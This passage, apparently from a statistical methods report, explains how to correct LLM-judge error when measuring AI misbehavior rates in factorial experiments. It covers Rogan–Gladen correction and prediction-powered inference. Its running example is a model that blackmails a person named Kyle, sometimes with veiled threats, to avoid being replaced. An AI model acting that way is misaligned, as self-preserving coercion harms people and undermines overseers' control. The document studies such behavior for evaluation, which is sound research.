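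Hiding the condition doesn't help if the judge's question is too broad. Li found an example in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations scored by the final state of a database. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o, but with GPT-6 Sol as the judge, GPT-4o was 17.8 points ahead. The judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed company policy, which forbade calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o, but breaking it didn't affect the official score. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's rejections of successful Claude conversations cited the rule.

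A fixed behavioral criterion avoids this by specifying the act that counts. It must also be possible to meet the criterion in every condition. If the definition of blackmail includes avoiding replacement, blackmail can only occur in the conditions with a threat. A definition such as "makes keeping the affair secret depend on something Kyle does" can be met in all four conditions.

Lynch and colleagues tested a stricter rubric, which stated that refusing, delaying or questioning an order counts as noncompliance even if the reasons are ethical. Under the version of the instructions that had caused the most errors, this rubric cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%. But the judge returned no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to give one. If a judge declines more often in one condition, leaving out those transcripts can distort the comparison, so researchers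 should count them by condition and have people label them.

A clear criterion may also fail to change the judge's standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that safety judges largely apply their own standard of safety, even when the instructions give them a different policy.

The model's visible reasoning could also affect a judge's error rate, because the judge may respond to the reasons as well as the act. Li tested a mild version of this by randomly showing judges a bug fix alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about another bug. Compared with the fix alone, adding the agent's own closing message changed the false-positive rate by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges. None of these differences was significant, and the intervals make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. Extra text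 from the agent therefore doesn't always sway a judge, but this result may not extend to a long deliberation about being replaced, which is very different from a short report about a bug fix.

Researchers can remove this influence by showing the judge only the model's actions, but the judge then loses evidence of intent, such as the reasoning behind Claude Sonnet 3.6's veiled message to Kyle. The judge will probably miss more veiled threats, which matters most if they are concentrated in one condition. Labeling every transcript both with and without the reasoning shows whether the measured interaction depends on the judge seeing it.

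Showing the judge only the actions also removes much of the variation in length. A simple rule, such as extracting every email the model sent, keeps researchers from choosing different material in different conditions. If the number of emails still varies, asking for one verdict on the whole set means that a false alarm on one email doesn't automatically count the transcript as misbehavior.

Evidence that judges favor their own model family is mixed. In Li's data on web agents, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures at a rate 5.7 percentage points higher than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's at a rate 7.9 points lower. In an experiment on a single model, a general preference for that model would affect every condition. A preference that varies by topic is the more serious risk, as with the Claude judges that mislabeled ethical refusals. Using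 a judge from a different family reduces this risk, and repeating the analysis with a second outside judge shows whether the result depends on the first.

Combining several judges is less dependable. In the customer-service data, requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error in the comparison to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail, because the judges' biases partly canceled. The coding judges tended to err in the same direction, and a majority vote among them still left a detectable error beyond constant shrinkage in 11 of the 20 version comparisons.

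### The same-action test

Researchers can extend the earlier check, in which the judge scores a transcript with and without the text that reveals its condition, by placing the same actions in every condition:

1. Draw actions from runs in all four conditions, and have people who don't know the condition label each one as misbehavior or not.
2. Insert each action into four transcripts that differ only in the condition. Exclude actions that make no sense in one of them or that count as misbehavior in only some.
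3. Have the judge score each transcript separately, in random order and with the same instructions. Submit some of them twice.
4. For each condition, calculate the share of misbehaving actions that the judge flags and the share of clean actions that it flags.

These shares estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate in each condition for this set of actions. Because the actions are the same, any systematic difference must come from the surrounding text. Repeating transcripts measures how much verdicts vary by chance. When Li submitted 100 identical bug fixes a second time, 9 to 14% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

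As an invented example, suppose a judge flags 90% of misbehaving actions with neither factor present, 88% with only the first, 89% with only the second and 78% with both, and its false-positive rate is always 5%. If the true misbehavior rates are 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, in the same order, the true interaction is 20 points. The measured interaction would be 11.6 points, compared with 17 if the judge flagged 90% of misbehaving actions in every condition. The lower sensitivity with both factors removes 6 points from that 17, and the smaller drops with one factor add back 0.6.

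The test uses human labels efficiently because each one applies to four transcripts. If the judge's verdict differs between two conditions for 15% of misbehaving actions, the difference in sensitivity can be estimated to within about 5 percentage points from 200 misbehaving actions, and to within about 2.4 from 1,000. Clean actions need a similar number of labels, especially if misbehavior is rare, because the false-positive rate then affects the observed rates more than sensitivity does.

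Adding a version of each transcript with irrelevant text as long as the threat helps separate the effect of the threat's content from that of its length. Researchers can also record which condition each action originally came from. If the judge misses more of the actions from the threat condition regardless of the surrounding text, those actions are probably harder to recognize. If it misses the same actions more often when the transcript includes the threat, the threat is affecting the verdict.

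The test's main weakness is that it has to exclude some of the messages most closely tied to the factor. For example, a demand that Kyle cancel the replacement makes sense only if someone has announced a replacement. Measuring the judge's error rates on the original transcripts still requires human labels from every condition.

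## Correction with measured error rates

A researcher who knows the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can undo its average error by solving *q* = *f* + *Jp* for the true rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Studies of AI systems already use it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar criticisms. GPT-5.4 judges the similarity, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and false-positive rate of 3.2%. The correction changed raw rates of 5 to 8% the most, and it changed a raw rate of about 20% by less than a point. That fits the crossover formula, which gives 19.9% as the rate at which this judge's errors cancel on average.

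The algebra is easy, but *s* and *f* must describe the judge's behavior in the condition being corrected, and measuring them takes human labels.

### The steps

1. Have people label a validation set of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and run the judge on the same transcripts with the same instructions.
2. Estimate *s* as the share of misbehaving transcripts that the judge flags, and *f* as the share of clean transcripts that it flags.
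3. Apply (*q* − *f*)/*J* to the observed rate in each condition.
4. Calculate the interaction from the corrected rates, on the chosen scale.
5. Calculate an interval that allows for chance in both the experiment and the validation set.

In an invented example, a study has 500 transcripts per condition and a validation set of 400 transcripts from extra runs, half of them misbehaving. The judge flags 180 of the 200 misbehaving transcripts and 10 of the 200 clean ones, so *s* is 90%, *f* is 5% and *J* is 0.85. Correction changes the observed rates of 13.5, 22, 22 and 47.5% to 10, 20, 20 and 50%. For the control condition, the calculation is (13.5 − 5)/0.85 = 10. The corrected interaction is 20 percentage points, or 1.25 as a ratio of risk ratios and 1.78 as a ratio of odds ratios.

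The validation transcripts must be a random sample within each true class. A sample of only flagged transcripts would put the judge's estimated sensitivity at 100%.

Sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer-transaction agents, illustrates the correction with a judge that catches about 20% of failures. A reported rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of about 50%. But the 20% is a share of failure patterns, while the reported rate is a share of conversation turns, so the paper treats the result as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

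### Uncertainty from both samples

For a single corrected rate, Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance, where *n* is the number of judged transcripts, $m_1$ the number of misbehaving validation transcripts and $m_0$ the number of clean ones:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

The first term is the sampling error in the observed rate. The second and third come from estimating *f* and *s*, and each has a weight that depends on how many transcripts belong to the class that rate applies to. In the control condition of the example, the first term alone gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and all three together give 2.4. Judging more transcripts shrinks only the first term, so the standard error can't fall below about 1.7 points without more human labels.

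Lee and colleagues also adjust their interval for small samples by adding about two flagged and two unflagged transcripts to the experiment, and one correct and one incorrect verdict to each validation class. Without these additions, a judge that happened to catch all 20 misbehaving transcripts in a small validation set would count as having a sensitivity of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whereas intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the crossover point.

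An interaction needs its own formula, because correcting all four conditions with the same *s* and *f* gives the four rates related errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the variance for a difference between two models. The false-positive rate cancels, so the only uncertainty left from the validation set is in *J*. The same argument for four conditions gives

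$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{I}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\sum \frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \hat{I}^2\left(\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{I}$ is the corrected interaction in percentage points and the sum runs over the four conditions. In the example, the standard error is about 4.5 points, of which 4.4 would remain even if *J* were known exactly. The 95% interval is 11 to 29 points. Adding up four separate variances as if the corrected rates were independent would give a standard error of 5.4, which is too large.

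Fiedler uses a bootstrap instead of a separate formula for each measure. The bootstrap repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, from the validation set and from the experiment, and recalculates the result each time. If every condition uses the same scenarios, the resampling should keep each scenario's transcripts together.

For ratios, the false-positive rate no longer cancels. The same data give a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.0 for the ratio of risk ratios and 1.0 to 3.2 for the ratio of odds ratios, so neither clearly rules out zero interaction. The estimates are less precise still when the behavior is rarer. With a true control rate of 1%, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 2.2 points, more than twice the rate itself, and any ratio with that rate in its denominator would be nearly useless.

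### Dividing the labels between the classes

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for choosing how many clean transcripts to label for each misbehaving one. For a judge with low error rates, the shortest interval around a single corrected rate comes from

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-s}}$$

When few transcripts are flagged, most are clean and *f* matters more, so the rule assigns more labels to clean transcripts. For the example judge, this means labeling about 4.5 clean transcripts per misbehaving one in the control condition, but only 0.8 where both factors are present. Since *s* and *f* are unknown, Lee and colleagues first estimate them by labeling a small pilot sample, such as 10 transcripts from each class, then use the estimates to divide the remaining labels.

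Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the exact version of the rule, which doesn't assume low error rates:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{(1-p)\sqrt{f(1-f)}}{p\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

It recommends 6.5 clean transcripts per misbehaving one in the control condition and 0.7 with both factors.

These rules apply to single rates. For an interaction in percentage points with shared error rates, only the precision of *J* matters. The best split for the example judge is then 58% misbehaving and 42% clean, regardless of the true rates, and an even split is almost as good.

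Choi and colleagues point out that nobody knows a transcript's true class until someone reads it. Across the four invented conditions, 25% of transcripts show misbehavior, so finding 200 such cases takes about 800 readings. That isn't worth the effort here, because a random sample of 400 would contain about 100 transcripts with misbehavior and 300 without, and the standard error of the interaction would still be about 4.5 points.

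### Predictive values and overall accuracy

Many papers report a judge's precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends on how common misbehavior is, so a value measured at one true rate can't reliably correct a count of flags at another. For the example judge, 15% of flags are right at a true rate of 1% and 86% at a true rate of 25%, even though *s* and *f* are the same.

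Using predictive values from one validation set in every condition can make an interaction less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose the validation set is a random sample from all four conditions, and 25% of its transcripts show misbehavior. The rate is about 85.7% among flagged transcripts and 3.4% among unflagged ones. Applying these two rates to the control condition gives an estimate of 14.5% instead of the true 10%. Applying them to the condition with both factors gives 42.5% instead of 50%. The corrected interaction is 14 percentage points, which is further from the true 20 than the uncorrected 17.

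Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations where the true rate differed between the validation and test data. Using predictive values gave biased estimates, and so did adding the validation set's average error to the raw rate. In a factorial experiment, adding the same average error to all four conditions would leave the interaction at 17 points, because the additions cancel. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased in these simulations, where the judge's *s* and *f* stayed constant.

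Predictive values also depend on how researchers choose validation cases. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the scorer's precision for one prompt was 67% in a sample chosen to include difficult answers and 96% in a balanced sample. A sample of difficult cases helps researchers find a judge's weaknesses, but it can't supply *s* and *f* for the correction, because difficult cases tend to have higher error rates within each class.

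Overall accuracy is no better, and it also varies with the true rate. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was correct about 84% of the time when checking GPT-5.5, but estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy through those verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking its answers directly. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly correct, which makes a lenient judge look accurate.

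The F1 score has a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) compared ways of deciding whether a recommended title exists in a catalog. A rule that accepted every title had an F1 of 0.78, higher than one of the real matching methods. Ravikumar instead chose the method whose reported rate was closest to the human one. That is sensible for measuring one rate, but the gap between the reported and human rates depends on the true rate, so it can't be assumed to stay the same in other conditions.

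### Size without power

Dividing by a known *J* restores the size of a percentage-point interaction but leaves *z* unchanged. If *J* is instead estimated from a validation set, the correction slightly reduces power, lowering *z* from 4.51 to 4.47 in the example.

A researcher who only wants to know whether there is an interaction in percentage points therefore needs no correction, as long as the judge's error is constant. Measuring the size of the interaction does require human labels, but a small number is enough. Using 40 labels instead of 400 raises the standard error only from 4.5 to 4.8 points. The other 360 labels are more useful for checking whether the judge's error is constant.

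### Shared and separate error rates

If the judge's error may differ between conditions, the researcher can estimate *s* and *f* separately in each. This avoids assuming constant error but leaves only 100 of the 400 labels for each condition. With 50 labels from each true class, the standard error rises to about 7.7 points, and the chance of detecting the 20-point interaction falls from over 99% to about 74%.

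| Use of 400 human labels | What must be constant | Standard error of the 20-point interaction |
|---|---|---|
| One *s* and *f* for all conditions | Judge error in all four conditions | 4.5 points |
| One *s* and *f* for each setting of the first factor | Judge error between settings of the second factor | 4.6 points |
| Separate *s* and *f* for each condition | Nothing between conditions | 7.7 points |
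| 100 random transcripts per condition, no judge | Nothing | 8.1 points |

The second row is a compromise for cases where the judge's error depends on the threat but not on the goal conflict. The researcher can then correct the conflict's effect separately with and without the threat. The false-positive rate cancels within each comparison, so letting the error rates differ with the threat loses almost no precision. This correction doesn't help with error that changes only when both factors are present.

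The third row requires more reading than it appears to, because only 10% of control transcripts show misbehavior and finding 50 cases there means reading about 500. Across all four conditions, people would read about 1,100 transcripts. If they instead labeled 1,100 randomly chosen transcripts and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 4.9 points.

Whether a judge saves human labels depends strongly on the true rate. By Choi and colleagues' formula, estimating a 50% rate with the example judge takes about 2.7 times fewer human labels than direct labeling. At a 10% rate it takes only 1.3 times fewer, and at 1% it takes almost seven times more. The formula leaves out the effort of finding both classes and assumes unlimited judge labels. In their data, using a judge saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. These comparisons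 are for single rates; sharing error rates saves far more labels when estimating an interaction, which is why it is tempting.

Using the same error rates to correct every condition is also risky. In the invented experiment with true rates of 10, 20, 20 and 30%, a false-positive rate of 15% when both factors are present creates a false interaction of 7 points. A researcher who measures *s* and *f* only in the control condition gets 90% and 5%, divides the 7 points by 0.85, and reports 8.2 points. Collecting more control labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Pooling labels from all four conditions gives about 8.5 points, because the average false-positive rate is higher and *J* is smaller. Only correcting each condition with its own error rates brings the estimate back to the true value of zero.

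*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* shows how imprecise a correction can be when it uses separate error rates for each prompt. The automatic scorer measured an 11.3-point increase in unsupported claims under a confident prompt compared with a neutral one. Correcting for error rates estimated from 48 rated answers per prompt reduced the increase to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Rating the 300 matched pairs of answers directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference ratings for both estimates came from a language model rather than from people.

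### A correction that made the error worse

Fiedler tested correction with shared error rates on real data, and in one case it turned a moderate error into a very large one. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer, so sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models. For the shared correction, he measured the error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might do when a new model replaces an old one.

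The differences below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Subject and judge | *J* for Gemma / Qwen | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
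| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33.0 or 21.8 points behind. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Qwen already scored higher on the raw verdicts. The correction then divided that difference by Qwen's *J* of 0.38, making it 2.6 times as large.

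Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why this happens. If Δ*s* and Δ*f* are the amounts by which the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on the new model exceed those on the old one, the new model's corrected rate is wrong on average by

$$\frac{\Delta s\,p + \Delta f\,(1-p)}{J}$$

The numerator is the same shift that condition-dependent error adds to an observed rate. Dividing by *J* enlarges this shift, so using the wrong error rates causes the largest errors in the corrected rate when the judge is poor. For Gemma in biology with Mistral Large, the formula predicts an error of about −45 points. The actual error was −52 points because dividing by *J* also enlarges chance errors in estimating *s* and *f*.

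Separate correction avoided a confident wrong answer, but its intervals in biology were more than 90 points wide. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts to improve precision. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but estimated a lead of 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

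Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a correction. The first is whether *J* is large enough to give stable estimates, though he sets no threshold. The second is whether the difference in *J* between the models is close to zero. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, that is evidence against sharing error rates. Including zero is not enough to justify sharing, since both intervals in math included zero and the shared correction still made Gemma look significantly worse than Qwen when the two were practically equal.

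Checking *J* alone can also miss important changes in *s* and *f*. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's false-positive rate was 16 points higher for Gemma than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These differences partly canceled in *J*, so the interval for the difference in *J* included zero. The shared correction estimated a 20.8-point lead when the real lead was 1.2 points. In a two-by-two experiment, if *s* and *f* were both 5 points higher with both factors present, *J* would be the same in all four cells, but the shared correction would add a false interaction of 5.9 points. Comparing *s* and *f* separately is therefore safer.

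Comparing a judge's error rates across conditions requires many labels. With 50 clean transcripts per condition, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% would be statistically significant less than half the time. Finding no significant difference in a small validation set is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is constant across conditions.

Fiedler recommends reporting *s*, *f* and *J* for each model with intervals, along with the difference in *J*, and making weaker claims when these look bad. He warns against choosing whichever estimator gives the most favorable result. The checks need labels from every model, so they bring back much of the labeling that shared error rates would have avoided.

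The biology case is extreme. The judges' *J* values were far below the example judge's 0.85, and the outcome was answer accuracy rather than misbehavior. The judges also had to assess the reasoning, while the benchmark scores only the final answer. If a judge rejected a lucky guess because its reasoning was bad, that counted as a judge error, and the two models may have made such guesses at different rates. But misbehavior experiments can have the same mismatch between the judge's question and the outcome. Li found that coding judges' errors varied between agents, which is another reason it is unsafe to reuse error rates without checking them.

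### Corrected rates below zero

A corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, which is common when misbehavior is rare. If the model never misbehaves in the control condition and the judge's false-positive rate is known to be 5%, a sample of 100 transcripts gives a negative estimate about 44% of the time.

When Ravikumar corrected the rates for four models tested on a movie catalog, three became negative. Between 0.6 and 2.7% of the recommended titles had appeared to be missing from the catalog, and the validation set for movies contained only three titles that really were missing. He kept the uncorrected rates as his main results.

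Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 100%, which is reasonable for a single rate. But replacing negative estimates with zero before calculating an interaction creates bias, because it removes errors in only one direction. In the control condition just described, the average estimate would rise from 0 to 1 point, and so would the interaction. Researchers should keep negative values when they add and subtract rates. This doesn't work for ratios, because a risk ratio is meaningless when the rate in its denominator is zero or negative.

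A corrected rate below zero by much more than its standard error suggests that the false-positive rate was measured on the wrong transcripts. A corrected rate well above 100% suggests that the sensitivity estimate is too low for that condition.

If the judge flags nothing, the correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* reports such a batch and concludes that a 0% judge rate can't put any limit on the true rate without human data. If human labels had shown a sensitivity of 20%, 100 unflagged transcripts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

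### Regressions that include judge error

A logistic regression with a modified curve builds *s* and *f* into the model, so researchers don't have to correct the rates first. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when a factor is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability of a flag is

$$q = f + J\,h(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_1 x_2), \qquad h(u) = \frac{e^u}{1+e^u}$$

Here *h* converts log odds into a true rate, and $\beta_3$ is the logarithm of the true interaction odds ratio. For a plain two-by-two experiment, the regression gives the same answer (1.78 in the example) as correcting the four rates and calculating the odds ratios. It is more useful when the study also includes scenarios, models or other predictors. The regression can't produce a negative rate, so if an observed rate is below *f*, the estimated log odds go toward minus infinity, and the software may report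 a huge coefficient or fail to converge.

The values of *s* and *f* can come from earlier studies or from a validation set. Hochstedler Webb and Wells review methods for both. Treating estimated error rates as exactly known makes the intervals too narrow. A joint analysis avoids this by using both the human label and the verdict for each validation transcript, and only the verdict for the others. The model can also use separate values of *s* and *f* for each condition, with the same loss of precision as before.

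Four observed rates can't determine six unknowns, the four true rates plus *s* and *f*. Leaving out the interaction term, so that the two factors' effects add up on the log-odds scale, still leaves five unknowns. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) proves that two binary factors are never enough, even in this additive model.

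Their theorem gives three ways to make the error rates estimable, assuming constant error and a positive *J*. The first is to vary one factor that has a real effect over at least four numerical levels. For example, an experiment could vary the time until the model's replacement over four values. The second is to vary two factors that both have real effects, with at least three levels for one of them. The third is to vary three binary factors that all have real effects.

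But all three results assume a model without interaction terms. Each added interaction is another unknown, and a model that allows all possible interactions has two more unknowns than observed rates, however many conditions the experiment has. Estimating judge error this way therefore requires assuming that at least some of the interactions the experiment could have measured are zero.

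## Correction with randomly audited transcripts

Researchers can correct each condition's rate by having people label a random sample of its transcripts, then adding the average difference (human label minus judge verdict) to the judge's measured rate. This works for any pattern of judge error and doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate, but it does require human labels from every condition.

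### The estimate for one condition

The method is called prediction-powered inference, after the 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. They designed it for studies that combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system, and its confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about that system. In a judged experiment, the predictions are the judge's verdicts and the trusted measurements are the human labels.

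Let *V* be 1 if the judge flags a transcript and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the human label in the same form. With *N* unaudited and *n* audited transcripts, the estimated true rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} V_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (Y_i - V_i)$$

In an invented example, each condition has 600 transcripts, and people label 100 of them chosen at random. The true rates are 10, 20, 20 and 50%, and the example judge gives these results on average:

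| Condition | Judge's rate, 500 unaudited | False positives among 100 audited | Misses among 100 audited | Correction (points) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 13.5% | 4.5 | 1 | −3.5 | 10% |
| First factor only | 22% | 4 | 2 | −2 | 20% |
| Second factor only | 22% | 4 | 2 | −2 | 20% |
| Both factors | 47.5% | 2.5 | 5 | +2.5 | 50% |

The interaction is then 50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 percentage points. The researcher can also use the four estimates to calculate risk ratios or odds ratios.

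The estimate is unbiased because a random audit sample has the same expected rates as the rest of the condition. The first average has expected value *q* and the second has expected value *p* − *q*, so their sum has expected value *p*. This holds for any *s* and *f*, so both can differ between conditions. In the earlier example, extra false positives with both factors present create a false interaction of 7 points. The judge flags 37.5% of transcripts in that condition, but the true rate is 30%. The audit measures this 7.5-point gap on average, and correcting each condition by its own gap removes the false interaction.

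If the judge declines to label some transcripts, the researcher can count them as unflagged in both samples, and the audit corrects for any misbehavior among them.

Researchers have to choose the transcripts to audit at random within each condition. If they audit the first 100 runs, or skip tedious transcripts, the gap they measure between the judge's labels and the auditors' labels may not match the gap in the unaudited transcripts. They also shouldn't use the audited transcripts to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then perform better on those transcripts than on the others.

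The human labels also have to be right, because the method estimates the rate that people would report if they labeled everything. Suppose the labelers catch 95% of misbehavior and wrongly flag 1% of clean transcripts in every condition. The estimated interaction would average 18.8 points instead of the true 20. Labeling errors that differ between conditions could create a false interaction, just as a judge's errors can.

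### Precision and tuning

The variance of the estimate for one condition is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{f(1-p) + (1-s)p - (p-q)^2}{n}$$

The first term is the sampling error in the judge's rate. The second depends on how often the judge and the human disagree, so a more accurate judge gives a more precise estimate. Because each condition has its own audit, the errors in the four estimated rates are independent and their variances add. In the example, the standard error of the interaction is about 6.2 points, compared with 8.1 using the 400 human labels alone.

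Averaging the judge's verdicts over all 600 transcripts, including the audited ones, reduces the standard error to 5.6 points. The estimate stays unbiased, and this version effectively gives the judge slightly less weight. *PPI++* (2023) goes further and chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. Its estimate is

$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\left(\bar{V}_{\text{unaudited}} - \bar{V}_{\text{audited}}\right)$$

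where the bars denote averages. Setting λ to 0 uses the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)\,(1 + n/N)}$$

Full weight would overcorrect. Suppose that by chance the judge flags 17% of the audited control transcripts but only 13% of the unaudited ones. The audit sample probably contains more misbehavior than usual, so the human rate should be lowered. But a third of the judge's flags in this condition are wrong, so the 4 extra points of flags probably reflect only about 2.6 extra points of misbehavior. The best λ here is 0.55, which lowers the human rate by 2.2 points rather than 2.6 because the flag rate in the unaudited sample is also affected by chance.

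In the other conditions, the best weights are 0.66 with either factor alone and 0.71 with both. Tuning reduces the standard error of the interaction to 5.4 points. Tuning matters more when misbehavior is rare. At a true rate of 1%, the human labels alone would estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.0 point, but the untuned method would have a standard error of 2.4 points because it adds the noise from false positives. Tuning reduces λ to 0.13 and the standard error to 0.94 points.

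In practice, the researcher has to estimate λ from the data, which the software library ppi_py does by default. The corrected estimate is exactly unbiased if λ doesn't depend on the human labels. Estimating λ from those same labels can introduce a small bias that disappears in large samples. A method that is right on average can still give an inaccurate result, as the large overestimate from PPI++ in Fiedler's biology comparison shows.

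### Limits on label savings

Extra judged transcripts can reduce the standard error only so far. In the example, doubling the unaudited transcripts to 1,000 per condition reduces the tuned standard error from 5.4 to 5.0 points, while doubling the audited ones to 200 reduces it to 4.1. With 100 audits per condition, even unlimited judged transcripts can't reduce it below 4.6.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this limit doesn't come from a poor choice of formula. If the audit is random and the method uses only verdicts and human labels, no unbiased estimator of a single rate has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. They express the benefit as the factor by which the judge multiplies the value of each human label. It can be at most

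$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. For the example judge, the maximum is 2.3 in the control condition, 3.1 with either factor alone and 3.6 with both. At a true rate of 1%, it is only 1.15.

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The result assumes the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. In a safety evaluation, success means behaving safely, so the limit applies when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are misbehaving transcripts. The example judge reaches this point when the true misbehavior rate falls to about 5%.

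A judge with a high agreement rate may still not reduce the number of labels needed, because its verdicts can be uncorrelated with the correct labels. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%.

Their experiments mostly found savings factors below the theoretical limit of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, a comparison of chatbot answers, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula applies to any judge. Li found a similarly small benefit in a paired audit of coding agents, where intervals were about 5% narrower.

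When Llama 3.1 405B judged answers on MMLU, using its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts saved somewhat more labels, but the number of labels needed still fell by a factor of less than two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings on tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. This may hold for recognizing explicit blackmail threats, but may not for veiled ones.

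### The efficient estimator and design-based supervised learning

Chen and colleagues derive an estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the researcher uses the audit to estimate the misbehavior rate among flagged and among unflagged transcripts, then weights each rate by that group's share of all transcripts in the condition and adds the results. In the control condition, 13.5% of transcripts are flagged. Two-thirds of flagged transcripts and about 1.2% of unflagged ones show misbehavior, so the estimate is 0.135 × 66.7% + 0.865 × 1.2% = 10%.

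These are predictive values, which distort an interaction when researchers measure them once and use them in every condition. Here they come from the same condition as the transcripts they correct, so differences in the true rate don't cause that distortion. In large samples, the estimated rate is as precise as the one from PPI++ with the best λ. It also can't be negative, unlike a Rogan–Gladen correction or the untuned audit estimate.

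Chen and colleagues also prove that, with the same random sample of human labels, even untuned prediction-powered inference estimates a single rate more precisely than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. In the example, estimating *s* and *f* separately from each condition's 100 audited transcripts would give the interaction a standard error of 7.2 points, compared with 6.2 for the untuned audit estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate directly how common misbehavior is.

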